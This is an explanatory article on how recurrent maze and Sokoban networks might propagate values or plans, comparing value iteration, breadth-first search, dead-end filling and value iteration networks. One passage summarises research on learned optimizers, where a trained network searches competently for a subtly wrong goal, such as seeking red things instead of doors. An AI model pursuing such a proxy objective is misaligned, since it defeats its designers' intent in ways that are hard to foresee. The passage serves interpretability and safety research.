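# Value propagation and plan propagation in recurrent maze and Sokoban networks

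## Mazes, Sokoban, value iteration and recurrent convolutional networks

A recurrent convolutional network is a neural network that keeps its working numbers on a grid and repeatedly updates every square by the same small rule. Researchers have trained these networks to solve mazes, marking the path from a start to a goal, and to play Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. In both cases, information travels through the network from square to square. It spreads like a wave across the maze in some maze solvers, while in Sokoban networks the planned route of a box grows longer bit by bit.

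Value iteration, the standard method for working out the best move in every situation, also passes numbers between neighbours, spreading outward from the reward at a goal. The trained networks may therefore have rediscovered it. This is hard to test because simpler algorithms also pass information between neighbouring squares, and on many mazes all of these algorithms find the same path.

### The two puzzles

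A grid maze is a rectangle of squares, some open and some wall. A traveller moves up, down, left or right from one open square to the next. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) describes the mazes that several of the network studies use. The network receives a colour picture of the maze, with the start in green and the goal in red, and must return a black-and-white picture with the path in white. The training mazes measure 9×9 pixels, forming a 5×5 lattice of rooms with one pixel between neighbours. The program that generates them never creates a loop, so only one path joins any two open squares without doubling back. It also always puts the start at a dead end.

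A much smaller maze is enough to explain the algorithms. The start is A1, the goal is A6, a dead-end branch hangs from A3, and everything else is wall:

```
A1  A2  A3  A4  A5  A6
        B1
        B2
        B3
```

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") is a video game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981. The player walks around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a marked target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes.

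Sokoban is hard because the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a long flat wall can only slide along it, so the level is lost if the box's target lies elsewhere. A single push can therefore make a level unsolvable, whereas a wrong turn in a maze only adds some steps. *Pushing Blocks*, a web page on puzzles of this family, credits Joseph Culberson with proving in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works on every level.

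### States, rewards and the Bellman backup

Value iteration applies to any problem that can be described by states, actions and rewards. A state is everything that matters for what can happen next. In a maze, that is just the square where the traveller stands, so the small maze above has nine states. In Sokoban, the state includes the positions of the player and every box. An empty 8×8 room with four boxes has about 38 million arrangements, though inner walls reduce this number. One number per square is therefore enough to cover every state of a maze, but not of Sokoban.

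An action is a move, and a reward is a number the player receives after each move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses typical Sokoban rewards: −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. A player who places all four boxes in 30 steps, without taking any off, receives a total of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. A player who places three, traps the fourth, and keeps moving until the 120-step limit ends with 3 − 12 = −9.

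The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward on the first move counts in full, one on the second is multiplied by γ, one on the third by γ², and so on. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, illustrates the effect with a short corridor where the reward for entering the goal is 1. With a discount of 0, only the move straight into the goal has any value. With a discount of 1, every move has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so it can't use the values to choose a direction. A discount of 0.9 favours the shorter route.

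The value of a state, V(s), is the return a player can expect from that state onward. It depends on how the player chooses moves, and here V(s) assumes the best possible choices. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from making move *a* in state *s* and choosing as well as possible afterwards. V(s) is therefore the largest Q(s, a) across the moves available in that state.

The values in neighbouring states constrain one another: a state is worth the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. As Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, point out, one gets value iteration by turning that equation into an update rule:

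$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

Here $V_k$ is the table of values after *k* rounds, $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s'*. Recomputing one state's value this way is called a Bellman backup. Value iteration backs up every state, then repeats with the new values until they stop changing. In a maze each move has only one possible outcome, so the sum has only one term, and the new value of a square is the largest, over its open neighbours, of the reward for stepping there plus γ times the neighbour's old value.

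### One small maze, three algorithms

Breadth-first search visits squares in order of their distance from a starting square. When run from the goal, A6, it labels that square 0, A5 1, A4 2, and so on, each time giving the next number to every unlabelled neighbour of the squares it has just reached. The edge of the labelled region is the wavefront. It reaches A3 at distance 3, splits to reach both A2 and B1 at distance 4, and reaches the start, A1, at distance 5. To read off the path, one starts at A1 and repeatedly steps to the neighbour with the smaller label.

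For value iteration, suppose entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. The game ends at A6, so its value stays at 0. All the other squares start at 0. In the first round only A5 changes, rising to 1, because it is the only square with a rewarded move. In the second round A4 becomes 0.9 because its neighbour A5 has a value of 1. A3 becomes 0.81 in the third round, A2 and B1 become 0.729 in the fourth, A1 and B2 become 0.6561 in the fifth, and B3 becomes 0.59049 in the sixth. A seventh round changes nothing. At A3 the action values are 0.81 for moving right and 0.6561 for moving left or down, so the best move is right.

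In each round, dead-end filling blocks every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. It does not use the distance to the goal. It blocks B3 in the first round. That leaves B2 with one open neighbour, so it blocks B2 in the second round and B1 in the third. A3 now has two open neighbours, like the rest of the corridor between start and goal, so the process stops.

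| Square | Breadth-first search: distance to A6 | Value iteration: final value | Dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A6 (goal) | 0 | 0 | stays open |
| A5 | 1 | 1 | stays open |
| A4 | 2 | 0.9 | stays open |
| A3 | 3 | 0.81 | stays open |
| A2 | 4 | 0.729 | stays open |
| A1 (start) | 5 | 0.6561 | stays open |
| B1 | 4 | 0.729 | blocked in round 3 |
| B2 | 5 | 0.6561 | blocked in round 2 |
| B3 | 6 | 0.59049 | blocked in round 1 |

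Breadth-first search stores a distance on each square, value iteration stores a value, and dead-end filling stores whether the square could still be on the path. The distances and values carry the same information, because a square at distance *d* has value 0.9 to the power *d* − 1, so each can be calculated from the other. But breadth-first search labels each square only once, while value iteration recomputes every square in every round and can handle uncertain moves or several rewards of different sizes. On a plain maze with a single goal, a grid of numbers that fall off with distance from the goal is consistent with either procedure.

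Neither distances nor values mark the path by themselves. A2 and B1 have the same distance and the same value, but only A2 lies on the route. A network that has to draw the path therefore needs an extra stage after the wave has passed. It could trace the route from the start, which takes another run of local steps, or it could send out a second wave from A1 and keep the squares where the two distances add up to 5. The sum is 5 for A2 (4 + 1) and 7 for B1 (4 + 3). Dead-end filling doesn't need this extra stage, because the squares that remain open are the path.

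The methods' running times also depend on different features of the maze. If the corridor between A3 and the goal were twenty squares longer, both waves from the goal would need twenty more rounds to reach the start. Dead-end filling would still finish in three rounds, because its running time depends on how deep the dead-end branches go.

The methods differ more in mazes with loops. Suppose a passage led from B3 around to A5. Then no square except the start and the goal would have a single open neighbour, so dead-end filling would remove nothing and leave both routes open. Breadth-first search and value iteration would still find the shorter route.

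### Why value iteration ends at one answer

Value iteration does not depend on starting from zeros, as the example did. If the largest gap between two tables of values for the same problem is *D* on any state, one round of backups on each table reduces the gap to at most γ*D*. For any given action, the immediate reward is the same in both backups and cancels out, which leaves the gap between the values of the next state, multiplied by γ. If the action has several possible outcomes, the backup averages over them, and averaging cannot enlarge the largest difference, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. Picking the best action cannot enlarge it either, because if each number in one list lies within γ*D* of its partner in another list, the two maxima also lie within γ*D* of each other.

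Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction. It has only one fixed point, because if the backup left two different tables unchanged, the gap between them would not shrink. Every starting table gets closer to that fixed point. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that after *k* rounds the largest error is at most γ to the power *k* times the initial error. With a discount γ of 0.9, the error falls below one hundredth of its initial size within 44 rounds.

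In the small maze, the error follows this bound exactly for five rounds, because the nearest square that the wave has not reached always has the largest error. In the sixth round, the error drops to zero. When moves have random outcomes, the error generally does not reach zero in a finite number of rounds. Sutton and Barto note that exact convergence formally takes infinitely many rounds, and that in practice one stops when a sweep changes the values only slightly.

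A bad starting table shows how the contraction works. Suppose every square except the goal starts at 2. In the first round A5 could collect 1 by entering the goal, but turning back to A4 seems to be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the backup writes 1.8. Each inflated value is computed from an inflated neighbour, so they all shrink by a tenth per round. In round 7 turning back is worth less than 1, and A5 settles at 1. A4 settles in round 8 and A3 in round 9, and the correct values spread outward until B3 reaches 0.59049 in round 12. With a discount of 1, the inflated values would never shrink. Turning back would always seem to be worth 2, and the table of 2s would be a fixed point too.

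The proof covers exact backups. According to the robotics textbook, approximating the values, or the choice of the best action, can change how the iteration behaves. A trained neural network would at best compute an approximation, so the theorem does not guarantee that it converges, even if it performs something like value iteration internally.

### Convolution, recurrence and the speed of information

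A convolutional network updates its grid by convolution. In the common 3×3 form, a square's new number is a weighted sum of its own old number and those of its eight neighbours, plus a constant. The nine weights form the kernel. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) stresses that the scheme is economical because all positions use the same nine weights and the same constant. At the border of the grid, zeros usually replace the missing neighbours, which keeps the output the same size as the input.

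A kernel with 0.9 in the place of the right-hand neighbour and 0 everywhere else sets each square to 0.9 times the previous value of the square to its right. If A5 starts with a 1, applying this kernel twice produces 0.9 on A4 and then 0.81 on A3. Along a straight corridor, this is part of value iteration, but a weighted sum cannot by itself choose the best of several neighbours or stop at a wall. For that, the network needs nonlinear functions after its convolutions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

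A network usually holds many grids, called channels, one for each kind of information. One channel might record where the walls are, and another which squares a wave has reached. Each kernel covers a 3×3 patch of every input channel, and the network has a separate kernel for each output channel, as *Introduction to deep learning* (2020) describes. A layer with 32 input channels and 32 output channels therefore has 3 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights, plus 32 constants. The count is the same for a 10×10 board as for a 100×100 board, so the convolutional part of a network can run on boards larger than any used in training.

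Recurrence adds a second kind of weight sharing. A recurrent network applies the same block of layers, with the same weights, at every iteration, whereas an ordinary deep network has different weights in each layer. In Knutson and colleagues' formulation of the maze solvers, the grid of activations after iteration *j* is a fixed function of the grid after iteration *j* − 1 and the maze itself, which is supplied again at each iteration so that information about the walls is not lost. Such a network can run for more iterations on a bigger maze, which is how DT-Net, a maze solver from 2022, handles mazes far larger than its training examples.

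Like a recurrent convolutional network, value iteration applies a fixed local rule to every square, repeating it until the values stop changing. Breadth-first search and dead-end filling also work this way, and the network's architecture doesn't obviously favour any of these algorithms.

The architecture limits how fast information can spread across the grid. After one 3×3 convolution, a square's number depends only on squares at most one step away, diagonals included. Each further convolution extends this distance by one step, so after *n* convolutions the number depends only on a window 2*n* + 1 squares wide, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the receptive field. A1 and A6 are five columns apart, so nothing the network computes at A1 can depend on the position of the goal until it has applied at least five convolutions.

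This limit concerns straight-line distance, since convolutions can carry signals through walls. In a winding maze, the goal may be two squares away through a wall but forty squares away along the corridor. Two convolutions are then enough for some signal from the goal to arrive. If the useful signal takes about forty, the network must have learned a rule that follows the corridors. A single iteration may also contain several convolutions. DRC(3,3), the Sokoban-playing network that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, has three convolutional layers and runs them three times for every move in the game. Those nine 3×3 convolutions are enough to carry a signal across an 8×8 playing area before a single move. The network also computes each channel's average and maximum over the whole board and feeds the results back to every square, so coarse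 summaries can travel faster than the kernels allow.

### Why researchers ask which algorithm it is

DRC(3,3) learns from rewards alone, with no search procedure programmed into it, yet it solves levels that seem to require looking ahead. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, based on whether the agent copes with new levels, learns from little data and improves with more time to compute. They asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should fail to count as planning merely because of its internal workings.

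Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, take the opposite view on a closely related concept. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. They worry about a network that does search, but for something slightly different from what its designers intended. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek red things, in which case it would navigate skilfully to the wrong place in a new maze with blue doors.

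Sokoban agents and maze solvers are small enough for researchers to examine their internals. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) ask whether DRC agents really plan or only appear to because they have learned complicated rules of thumb. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also distinguish plans from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as producing several complete or partial plans, evaluating where they lead, and selecting the best. A network could therefore contain a plan without searching. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) look for the procedure the network uses, because an agent that takes long sequences of actions may reach its goal in ways that are hard to foresee.

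In the small maze, a network that ran value iteration would store a number for each square representing how good it is to be there, and would choose moves by comparing those numbers. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an optimizer. A network that filled in dead ends would draw the same path without scoring anything. Adding a loop to the maze would distinguish the two networks, because the first should still find the shortest route, while the second would return the whole loop.

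## Networks built by hand to spread reachability, and whether training finds them

A convolutional network can pass a signal from square to square. To show that it can also send the signal along a maze's corridors and stop it at the walls, one can choose the weights by hand and prove that they work. Ringel and de Bem (2018) did this in *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks*, then trained the same network from random weights to see whether it would find the same solution.

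Ringel and de Bem's network only has to determine whether a path exists from the start to the centre of a maze. It receives an L×L maze and a second grid that marks the start, a 2×2 patch, with ones. Each square of the maze is open with a probability of about 0.593, known as the percolation threshold, which produces irregular caves with loops and open areas rather than corridors. With fewer open squares, long connections become exponentially rare, and with more, the chance of a connection hardly depends on distance. Ringel and de Bem chose the threshold because it is the only density at which the typical problem gets harder as the maze grows.

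### One layer, one step of breadth-first search

The network keeps a single grid of numbers between 0 and 1. Layer *i* computes a new grid from the old one:

$$H_i = \sigma(K_{hot} * H_{i-1} + K * I + b)$$

Here $H_{i-1}$ is the previous grid, $I$ is the maze (1 for open, 0 for wall), the star is convolution and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps large negative numbers to nearly 0 and large positive ones to nearly 1. Every layer uses the same kernels and takes the maze as input again, so the network is effectively recurrent.

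The hand-chosen kernel $K_{hot}$ has the shape of a plus sign:

```
0  λ  0
λ  λ  λ
0  λ  0
```

The other kernel, $K$, covers one square and has the weight 5λ, and the constant *b* is −5.5λ. Let *S* be the sum of the old numbers on a square and its four neighbours, which is at most 5. The sigmoid then receives λ(*S* − 0.5) on an open square and λ(*S* − 5.5) on a wall. A square counts as On if its number is above 0.9, and as Off if it is close to 0. With λ at 9.727, there are three cases:

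- On a wall, the sigmoid receives at most −4.86 and returns less than 0.008. Walls stay Off whatever surrounds them.
- On an open square where at least one of the five numbers is On, it receives at least 3.89 and returns about 0.98. The square turns On, or stays On.
- On an open square where all five numbers are Off, the square should stay Off. This case is delicate because Off is not exactly zero. If all five squares hold 0.021, then *S* is 0.105, the sigmoid receives −3.84, and it returns 0.021 again.

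The last case explains the odd value of λ. When λ is below about 9.727, a wide open area has no such resting level. At each layer, the sigmoid returns slightly more than the squares held before, so the faint activity builds up until the whole area is On.

A 3×3 patch of On and Off squares, with either a wall or an open square at its centre, has 1,024 possible configurations. The three cases cover 512, 496 and 16 of them, which completes the proof that each layer performs exactly one step of breadth-first search from the start. In the small maze from the previous section, starting from A1, the first layer turns on A2, the second A3, the third A4 and B1, the fourth A5 and B2, and the fifth A6 and B3. A final stage checks whether the goal is On. If a wall replaced A4, the goal would stay Off no matter how many layers followed.

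Once the wave has passed, A2 and A5 hold nearly the same number. The grid then shows which squares the start can reach but not their distance, which appears only in the layer at which each square switched on. Value iteration produces an equally flat table when the discount is 1 and moves carry no penalty, as in Murphy's corridor. On a grid of zeros and ones, adding up the neighbours and applying a threshold gives the same result as taking their maximum. One could therefore call this network a special case of value iteration, but its final values lack the information needed to choose a direction.

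The number of layers sets how far the wave can go. The network always answers correctly for an unsolvable maze, but for a solvable one it does so only if the shortest path is no longer than the number of layers. In the worst case, a single corridor folds back and forth through the whole grid, and a maze of side L needs a number of layers proportional to L². Such mazes are rare, and at the percolation threshold the typical shortest path grows only a little faster than the straight-line distance. Ringel and de Bem estimate that a number of layers growing roughly as L^1.2 is enough for nearly all large mazes. Doubling L therefore multiplies the number of layers needed by 4 in the worst case and by about 2.3 in the typical case.

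### What training found

Ringel and de Bem trained 16-layer networks on 16×16 mazes and 32-layer networks on 32×32 mazes. On the smaller mazes, with 10,000 examples and random positive starting weights below about 0.87, three of seven runs reached an error of about 9%, against a baseline of 50%. All three had learned a version of the wave that spreads from the start in a checkerboard pattern, lighting alternate squares instead of filling the region. This wave can miss the exit, and Ringel and de Bem attribute the remaining error to that. The limited depth may also have contributed, because 16 layers cannot follow a path of more than 16 steps. For later calculations with the hand-built weights on 24×24 and 36×36 mazes, they used 128 layers to make errors from limited depth negligible.

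With negative weights allowed, 14 training runs on the small mazes never got below 44% error. The slight gain over the baseline came from a shortcut that does not use the start position: a maze with many walls near its centre is less likely to be solvable. On 32×32 mazes, every run ended with a shortcut of this kind, even with positive starting weights, different learning rates and training sets of different sizes.

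They then tried to remove the shortcut by picking, for each maze, five starts that could reach the centre and five that could not, so that the network could not predict the answer from the walls alone. The error stayed at 50% for both sizes. The weights of the final stage had shrunk almost to zero, and the network gave nearly the same uncertain answer to every maze.

The difficulty seems to arise earlier in training, not close to the correct solution, where the slope of the error hardly depends on the size of the maze. Information about the start enters only at the first layer and has to pass through all the others, whereas every layer receives the walls again. If a signal typically fades over χ layers, the start's influence on the output of an L-layer network is roughly e^(−L/χ), and that of the nearby walls is roughly e^(−1/χ). With χ = 4, these are 0.018 and 0.78 for 16 layers. With 32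 layers, the start's influence drops to 0.0003. Slightly stronger weights therefore add a lot of irrelevant variation to the answers and very little useful information. The training objective penalises confident wrong answers, so training reduces the weights again.

Ringel and de Bem present this as a conjecture. To support it, they followed 100 random routes through the space of possible weights, from the failed solution to the checkerboard one. On every route, irrelevant variation dominated in a large region around the failed solution.

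Convolution makes the wave possible, but training does not always find it, so a maze solver's architecture is not evidence that it spreads anything along the corridors. The failures here may not apply to the maze solvers in later studies, however. This network had one channel and learned from one yes-or-no label per maze, while the later ones have many channels and learn from pictures of the whole path, which give them feedback on every square.

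Even a network that has learned to spread the wave can contain rare faults. When Ringel and de Bem lowered λ by 0.227 from its critical value, the wave spread correctly for 19 layers. At layer 20, faint activity appeared in a large open area far from the start. By layer 23 it was fully On and spreading like a genuine wave. They call this fault a bug, and it can make an unsolvable maze look solvable. It needs a large open area, since walls dampen the faint activity around them, and its frequency is proportional to about e^(−1.7/δ), where δ is the shortfall in λ. That factor is about 0.0006 for a shortfall of 0.227 and 0.00000004 for a shortfall of 0.1. A network can therefore score perfectly on its test mazes and then fail abruptly on a larger collection that happens to include a bigger open area.

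### Taking the maximum instead of a sum

*Generation of Paths in a Maze using a Deep Network without Learning* (Kulvicius, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that needs no training. Each layer replaces every square's number with the largest number in the surrounding 3×3 patch (max pooling). It then adds 1 at the source, subtracts a very large number at every wall, and replaces negative results with zero.

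Suppose the source is A6, the goal of the small maze, and its starting value is 1. After one layer, A6 holds 2 and A5 holds 1. After five layers, the corridor cells from A6 to A1 hold 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. One can then read off a path as in breadth-first search, but by moving to larger numbers. The 3×3 patch includes diagonal neighbours, so a diagonal step counts as one move.

This grid does record distance, and it matches value iteration exactly. Subtracting 6 from each number in the corridor gives 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, −5, which are the values when each move has a reward of −1 and the discount is 1. The match holds at every layer, because subtracting *n* + 1 after layer *n* makes each layer a Bellman backup that takes the best neighbour's value and deducts 1. Breadth-first search would fill in the same distances. Value iteration networks, a family of trainable planners, also have a maximum over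 the available moves built into their architecture.

However, each layer after the fifth would add 1 to every square in the corridor, so the activations never settle. This network would fail a test for value iteration that requires the activations to stop changing, even though the differences between squares have already reached their final values.

The network needs as many layers as there are steps in the shortest path from the source to the farthest reachable square. For an empty grid of *n*×*n* squares with the source in the middle, that is *n*/2. On realistic maps, Kulvicius and colleagues usually needed between *n* and 2*n* layers. A winding 101×101 maze needed 450, or about 4.5*n*, and the theoretical worst case, a corridor that winds between two interlocking comb-shaped walls, needs about *n*²/2. Adding sources reduces the number of layers needed because the waves start in several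 places at once. On a 332×709 map of central Berlin with 33 taxi positions as sources, 160 layers were enough to find the nearest taxi for each of eight customers.

Kulvicius and colleagues compare their method with an older brain-inspired network in which each unit takes a weighted average of its neighbours' activity. The averaging sometimes leads to a path that is not the shortest. The activity also falls exponentially with distance from the source, until it is numerically indistinguishable from zero. Kulvicius and colleagues found no settings for the older network that worked on grids larger than 500×500.

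Discounted values fade in the same way. With a discount of 0.9, the values of neighbouring squares fifty steps from the goal differ by less than 0.001, and about 830 steps out the values drop below the range that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision. A trained network's weights are only approximately correct, so it would probably fail to distinguish neighbouring squares at a much shorter distance. A network that solves mazes with paths hundreds of squares long is therefore unlikely to store discounted values in this literal form, unless its discount is very close to 1.

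### Waves in models of the brain

Neuroscientists have proposed waves of this kind to explain how animals find their way. Ponulak and Hopfield (2013), in *Rapid, parallel path planning by propagating wavefronts of spiking neural activity*, model a sheet of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. A wave crosses the sheet once and changes the strength of the connections between cells, which then indicate which way to go from every location. A researcher who looked only at the cells' activity afterwards would miss this information, because it is stored in the connections.

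Khajeh-Alijani, Urbanczik and Senn (2015), in *Scale-Free Navigational Planning by Neuronal Traveling Waves*, use an ongoing wave that travels outward from the goal. Differences in firing time between neighbouring neurons give the direction of the shortest path. These differences build up at any distance from the goal, so the signal does not fade as it does in the averaging network.

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen et al., 2025) proposes that a network plans by settling into a stable pattern of activity that covers both space and time, rather than by using a single map of space. A reviewer objected that the network's reward inputs already depend on future times and locations. The inputs may therefore already contain most of the plan. The hand-built maze networks do not have this problem, because their inputs show only the walls and the marked squares.

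*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) includes a maze planner as part of a much broader theory that brains represent rules and goals as constraints. Each open square has a unit that is either active or silent. The planner activates the goal's unit at time 0. A silent unit becomes active one step after any of its neighbours, provided its fatigue is below 0.5. Becoming active raises a unit's fatigue by 4, after which the fatigue decays by 1% per step, so the unit cannot become active again for about 208 steps.

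He and Wu prove that this wavefront reaches each square exactly once, at a time equal to its distance from the goal. Suppose this holds for all squares up to distance *d* − 1. A square at distance *d* has a neighbour at *d* − 1, which fired one step earlier, so it fires at time *d*. It cannot fire sooner, because none of its neighbours is closer than *d* − 1. Squares behind the front do not fire again because they are still fatigued. Two steps of fatigue would be enough to prevent them from firing again, because by then the front has moved out of reach. Squares near the goal fired first, so their fatigue has decayed the most. In the small maze, at time 6, fatigue is 3.80 on A6, 3.84 on A5, and so on up to 4.00 on A1. Moving from the start to the least fatigued neighbour at each step gives a shortest path.

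The proof applies to mazes of any size, and the experimental results are consistent with it. The planner found a shortest path in all 1,000 test mazes of Maze-Hard, a benchmark of 30×30 mazes on which trained reasoning models score between 74.5% and 86.73%. It also solved every loop-free maze He and Wu generated, up to 240×240 squares. On the largest mazes, the fatigue decays to such small values that He and Wu had to store its logarithm.

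The result provides little evidence about what networks learn, because He and Wu set the wave's rules themselves. Training determined only the order of directions for breaking ties and the end from which the wave starts. These choices affect whether the planner matches the benchmark's stored path, which it also did every time, but not whether it finds a shortest path. He and Wu describe the wave as breadth-first search and compare its mechanism to that of Ponulak and Hopfield.

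Their theory also connects the wave to value. It assigns each state a number that sums the contributions of all routes to the goal, whereas value iteration keeps only the best route. As the best route gets more weight relative to the others, the logarithm of this number, suitably scaled, approaches minus the distance to the goal. The maze experiment ran only the wave that appears in this limit, not the sum itself.

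As a control, He and Wu removed the signal from the goal and kept only local rules about what a path looks like, such as the rule that each square along it has two neighbours on the path. This version found no valid path in any test maze. They conclude that local rules cannot determine where a path should go, but the control tested only one set of rules. Dead-end filling also uses only local rules, and it solves every maze that has no loops.

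## Trainable planners with value iteration built in

Ringel and de Bem fixed a network's layout and relied on training to find weights that would produce a wave, but training often failed to find them. Other designers have built the steps of value iteration into the layout, so the network only has to learn the rewards and the rules of movement. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known of these planners, the value iteration network (VIN), in *Value Iteration Networks*. They wanted a network that could handle unfamiliar maps, because ordinary convolutional networks learned good moves for their training maps but did much worse on new ones.

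DT-Net and the DRC have no built-in value iteration planner. If any trained network stores true values, they should be easiest to find in a VIN.

### How a value iteration network works

The input is a picture of the map that marks the obstacles and the goal. A small convolutional network turns it into a reward map, *R*, with one number per square. Nobody specifies these rewards, so the network has to learn them. It also keeps a value map, *V*, which starts at zero everywhere, and repeats two operations:

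$$Q_a(i,j) = \sum_{(i',j')} \Big[ W^R_a(i'-i,\, j'-j)\, R(i',j') + W^V_a(i'-i,\, j'-j)\, V_k(i',j') \Big]$$

$$V_{k+1}(i,j) = \max_a Q_a(i,j)$$

The sum runs over the 3×3 patch around square (*i*, *j*). The first operation is a convolution with one output channel per action *a*, so each action, such as moving left, has its own grid of action values. Each channel has one kernel for the reward map and another for the value map. The second operation takes the largest action value on each square as the square's new value.

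| Bellman backup | Value iteration network |
|---|---|
| Immediate reward for an action | Convolution over the learned reward map |
| Discount times the expected value of the next state | Convolution over the old value map, whose weights combine the discount and the transition probabilities |
| Action value Q(s, a) | The sum of the two convolutions, in the channel for that action |
| Maximum over actions | Maximum across the channels on each square |
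| One round of backups on every state | One pass through both operations |

The network repeats the two operations *K* times with the same weights. With 3×3 kernels, the goal's reward travels at most one square per repetition, so *K* has to grow with the map. Tamar and colleagues used 20 repetitions on 16×16 maps in one experiment. After the repetitions, the network keeps only the action values on the agent's own square, a step they call attention. This loses nothing if the values are correct, because each action value already accounts for the rest of the route. A final layer turns the action values into a probability for each move.

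For the main experiments, Tamar and colleagues trained the network to imitate shortest paths. They compared the network's move with the correct one and backpropagated the error through all *K* repetitions to adjust the kernels and the part of the network that produces the reward map.

On new 28×28 maps with scattered obstacles, the VIN reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% and 76.6% for two convolutional networks without a planner. The second network had a slightly lower error on individual moves than the VIN, but its errors evidently fell at points where they ruined the route. Sharing the weights across repetitions also helped. On 16×16 maps, a version with separate weights for each repetition succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the shared-weight version, and the gap widened with less training data.

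### What one kernel for every square leaves out

The kernels are the same on every square and every map, but the effect of a move varies. In the small maze, moving down from A3 leads to B1, while moving down from A2 runs into a wall. Tamar and colleagues' general formulation allows the transitions to depend on the map, but their maze network uses fixed kernels. It therefore has to treat walls as squares the traveller can enter and use the reward map to discourage entering them.

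Suppose the reward map holds 1 at the goal, −10 on walls and 0 elsewhere. We set the weights by hand so that, for each of the four moves, the kernels add the reward of the square in that direction to 0.9 times that square's value. The network then chooses the correct move on every open square between the start and the goal, and on every square of the dead-end branch.

Its values are still wrong, because a fixed kernel also cannot represent that the game ends at A6. The traveller can step back to A5 and enter the goal again, collecting another reward every second move. The value of A5 therefore approaches 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, instead of 1. The values of the other open squares, except the goal, also approach 5.26 times their true values. The goal's value approaches 4.74 instead of 0. Even the value of the wall square above A6 approaches 5.26, because the penalty applies only to entering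 a wall, and the traveller can step from there to the goal without one.

The wall penalty can also be too small. Suppose there is no discount, and the penalty is 1 for each ordinary move and 10 for entering a wall. Crossing a wall one square thick then has a total penalty of 11, so the network plans a path through the wall instead of a detour of 12 moves. *Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason why such planners fail on larger maps. A penalty that suits the detours in small training maps is too small for longer ones. Discounting could solve the problem in principle. With a discount of 0.9, no detour can have a total penalty above 10, so the same wall penalty would work on a map of any size. But training doesn't favour a penalty that large if a smaller one works on all the training maps.

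Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, point out further differences from exact value iteration. The maximum includes impossible moves, and the reward map cannot penalise a move between two squares without penalising one of the squares. The reward and value kernels are also separate, so they need not describe the same movement. In practice, the channels do not have to match individual moves either. Ishida and Henriques gave their VIN 40 action channels for mazes with eight directions of movement, and each channel's function was learned in training.

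### Blocking value at walls

Nardelli and colleagues replaced the fixed kernels with a number *p* for each square, which the network computes from the map. A value of *p* near 1 lets value pass through the square, and a value near 0 blocks it. Their first design, VProp, still allowed negative rewards, so it could learn to mark walls with penalties and run into the same difficulty on larger maps. Their second, MVProp, spreads only positive rewards:

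$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max\Big( v_k(s),\ \max_{s'} \big[\, r(s) + p(s)\,(v_k(s') - r(s)) \,\big] \Big)$$

Here *s'* ranges over the neighbours of square *s*, and the values start equal to the rewards *r*. In the small maze, if *r* is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and *p* is 0.9 on open squares and 0 on walls, the values along the corridor from A6 to A1 end up as 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.6561 and 0.59049. The walls stay at 0. Each open square other than the goal has 0.9 times its value in exact value iteration, so the squares are ranked correctly.

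This update also differs from value iteration in that it keeps the old value whenever that is larger, so values can rise but never fall. This would affect a disturbance test. If every square started at 2, they would all stay at 2, whereas ordinary value iteration with a discount of 0.9 would gradually correct them.

Nardelli and colleagues trained these planners by reinforcement learning on maps with randomly placed blocks covering 30% of the area. On 64×64 maps, MVProp reached the goal every time, VProp 53.2% of the time and the VIN 4.0%. VProp's results varied widely between training runs. Reaching the goal on these maps mostly takes short detours around blocks, so they are easier than mazes of the same size with long corridors.

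### Replacing the maximum

Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) asked in *Gated Path Planning Networks* whether a planner needs the structure of value iteration. They described the VIN as an ordinary recurrent network with an unusual nonlinearity, the maximum over channels, and replaced that maximum with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit. The LSTM keeps a memory on each square and computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of it to keep and how much new information to add. The resulting gated path planning network (GPPN) still passes information between nearby squares, but no single operation in it corresponds to choosing the best move.

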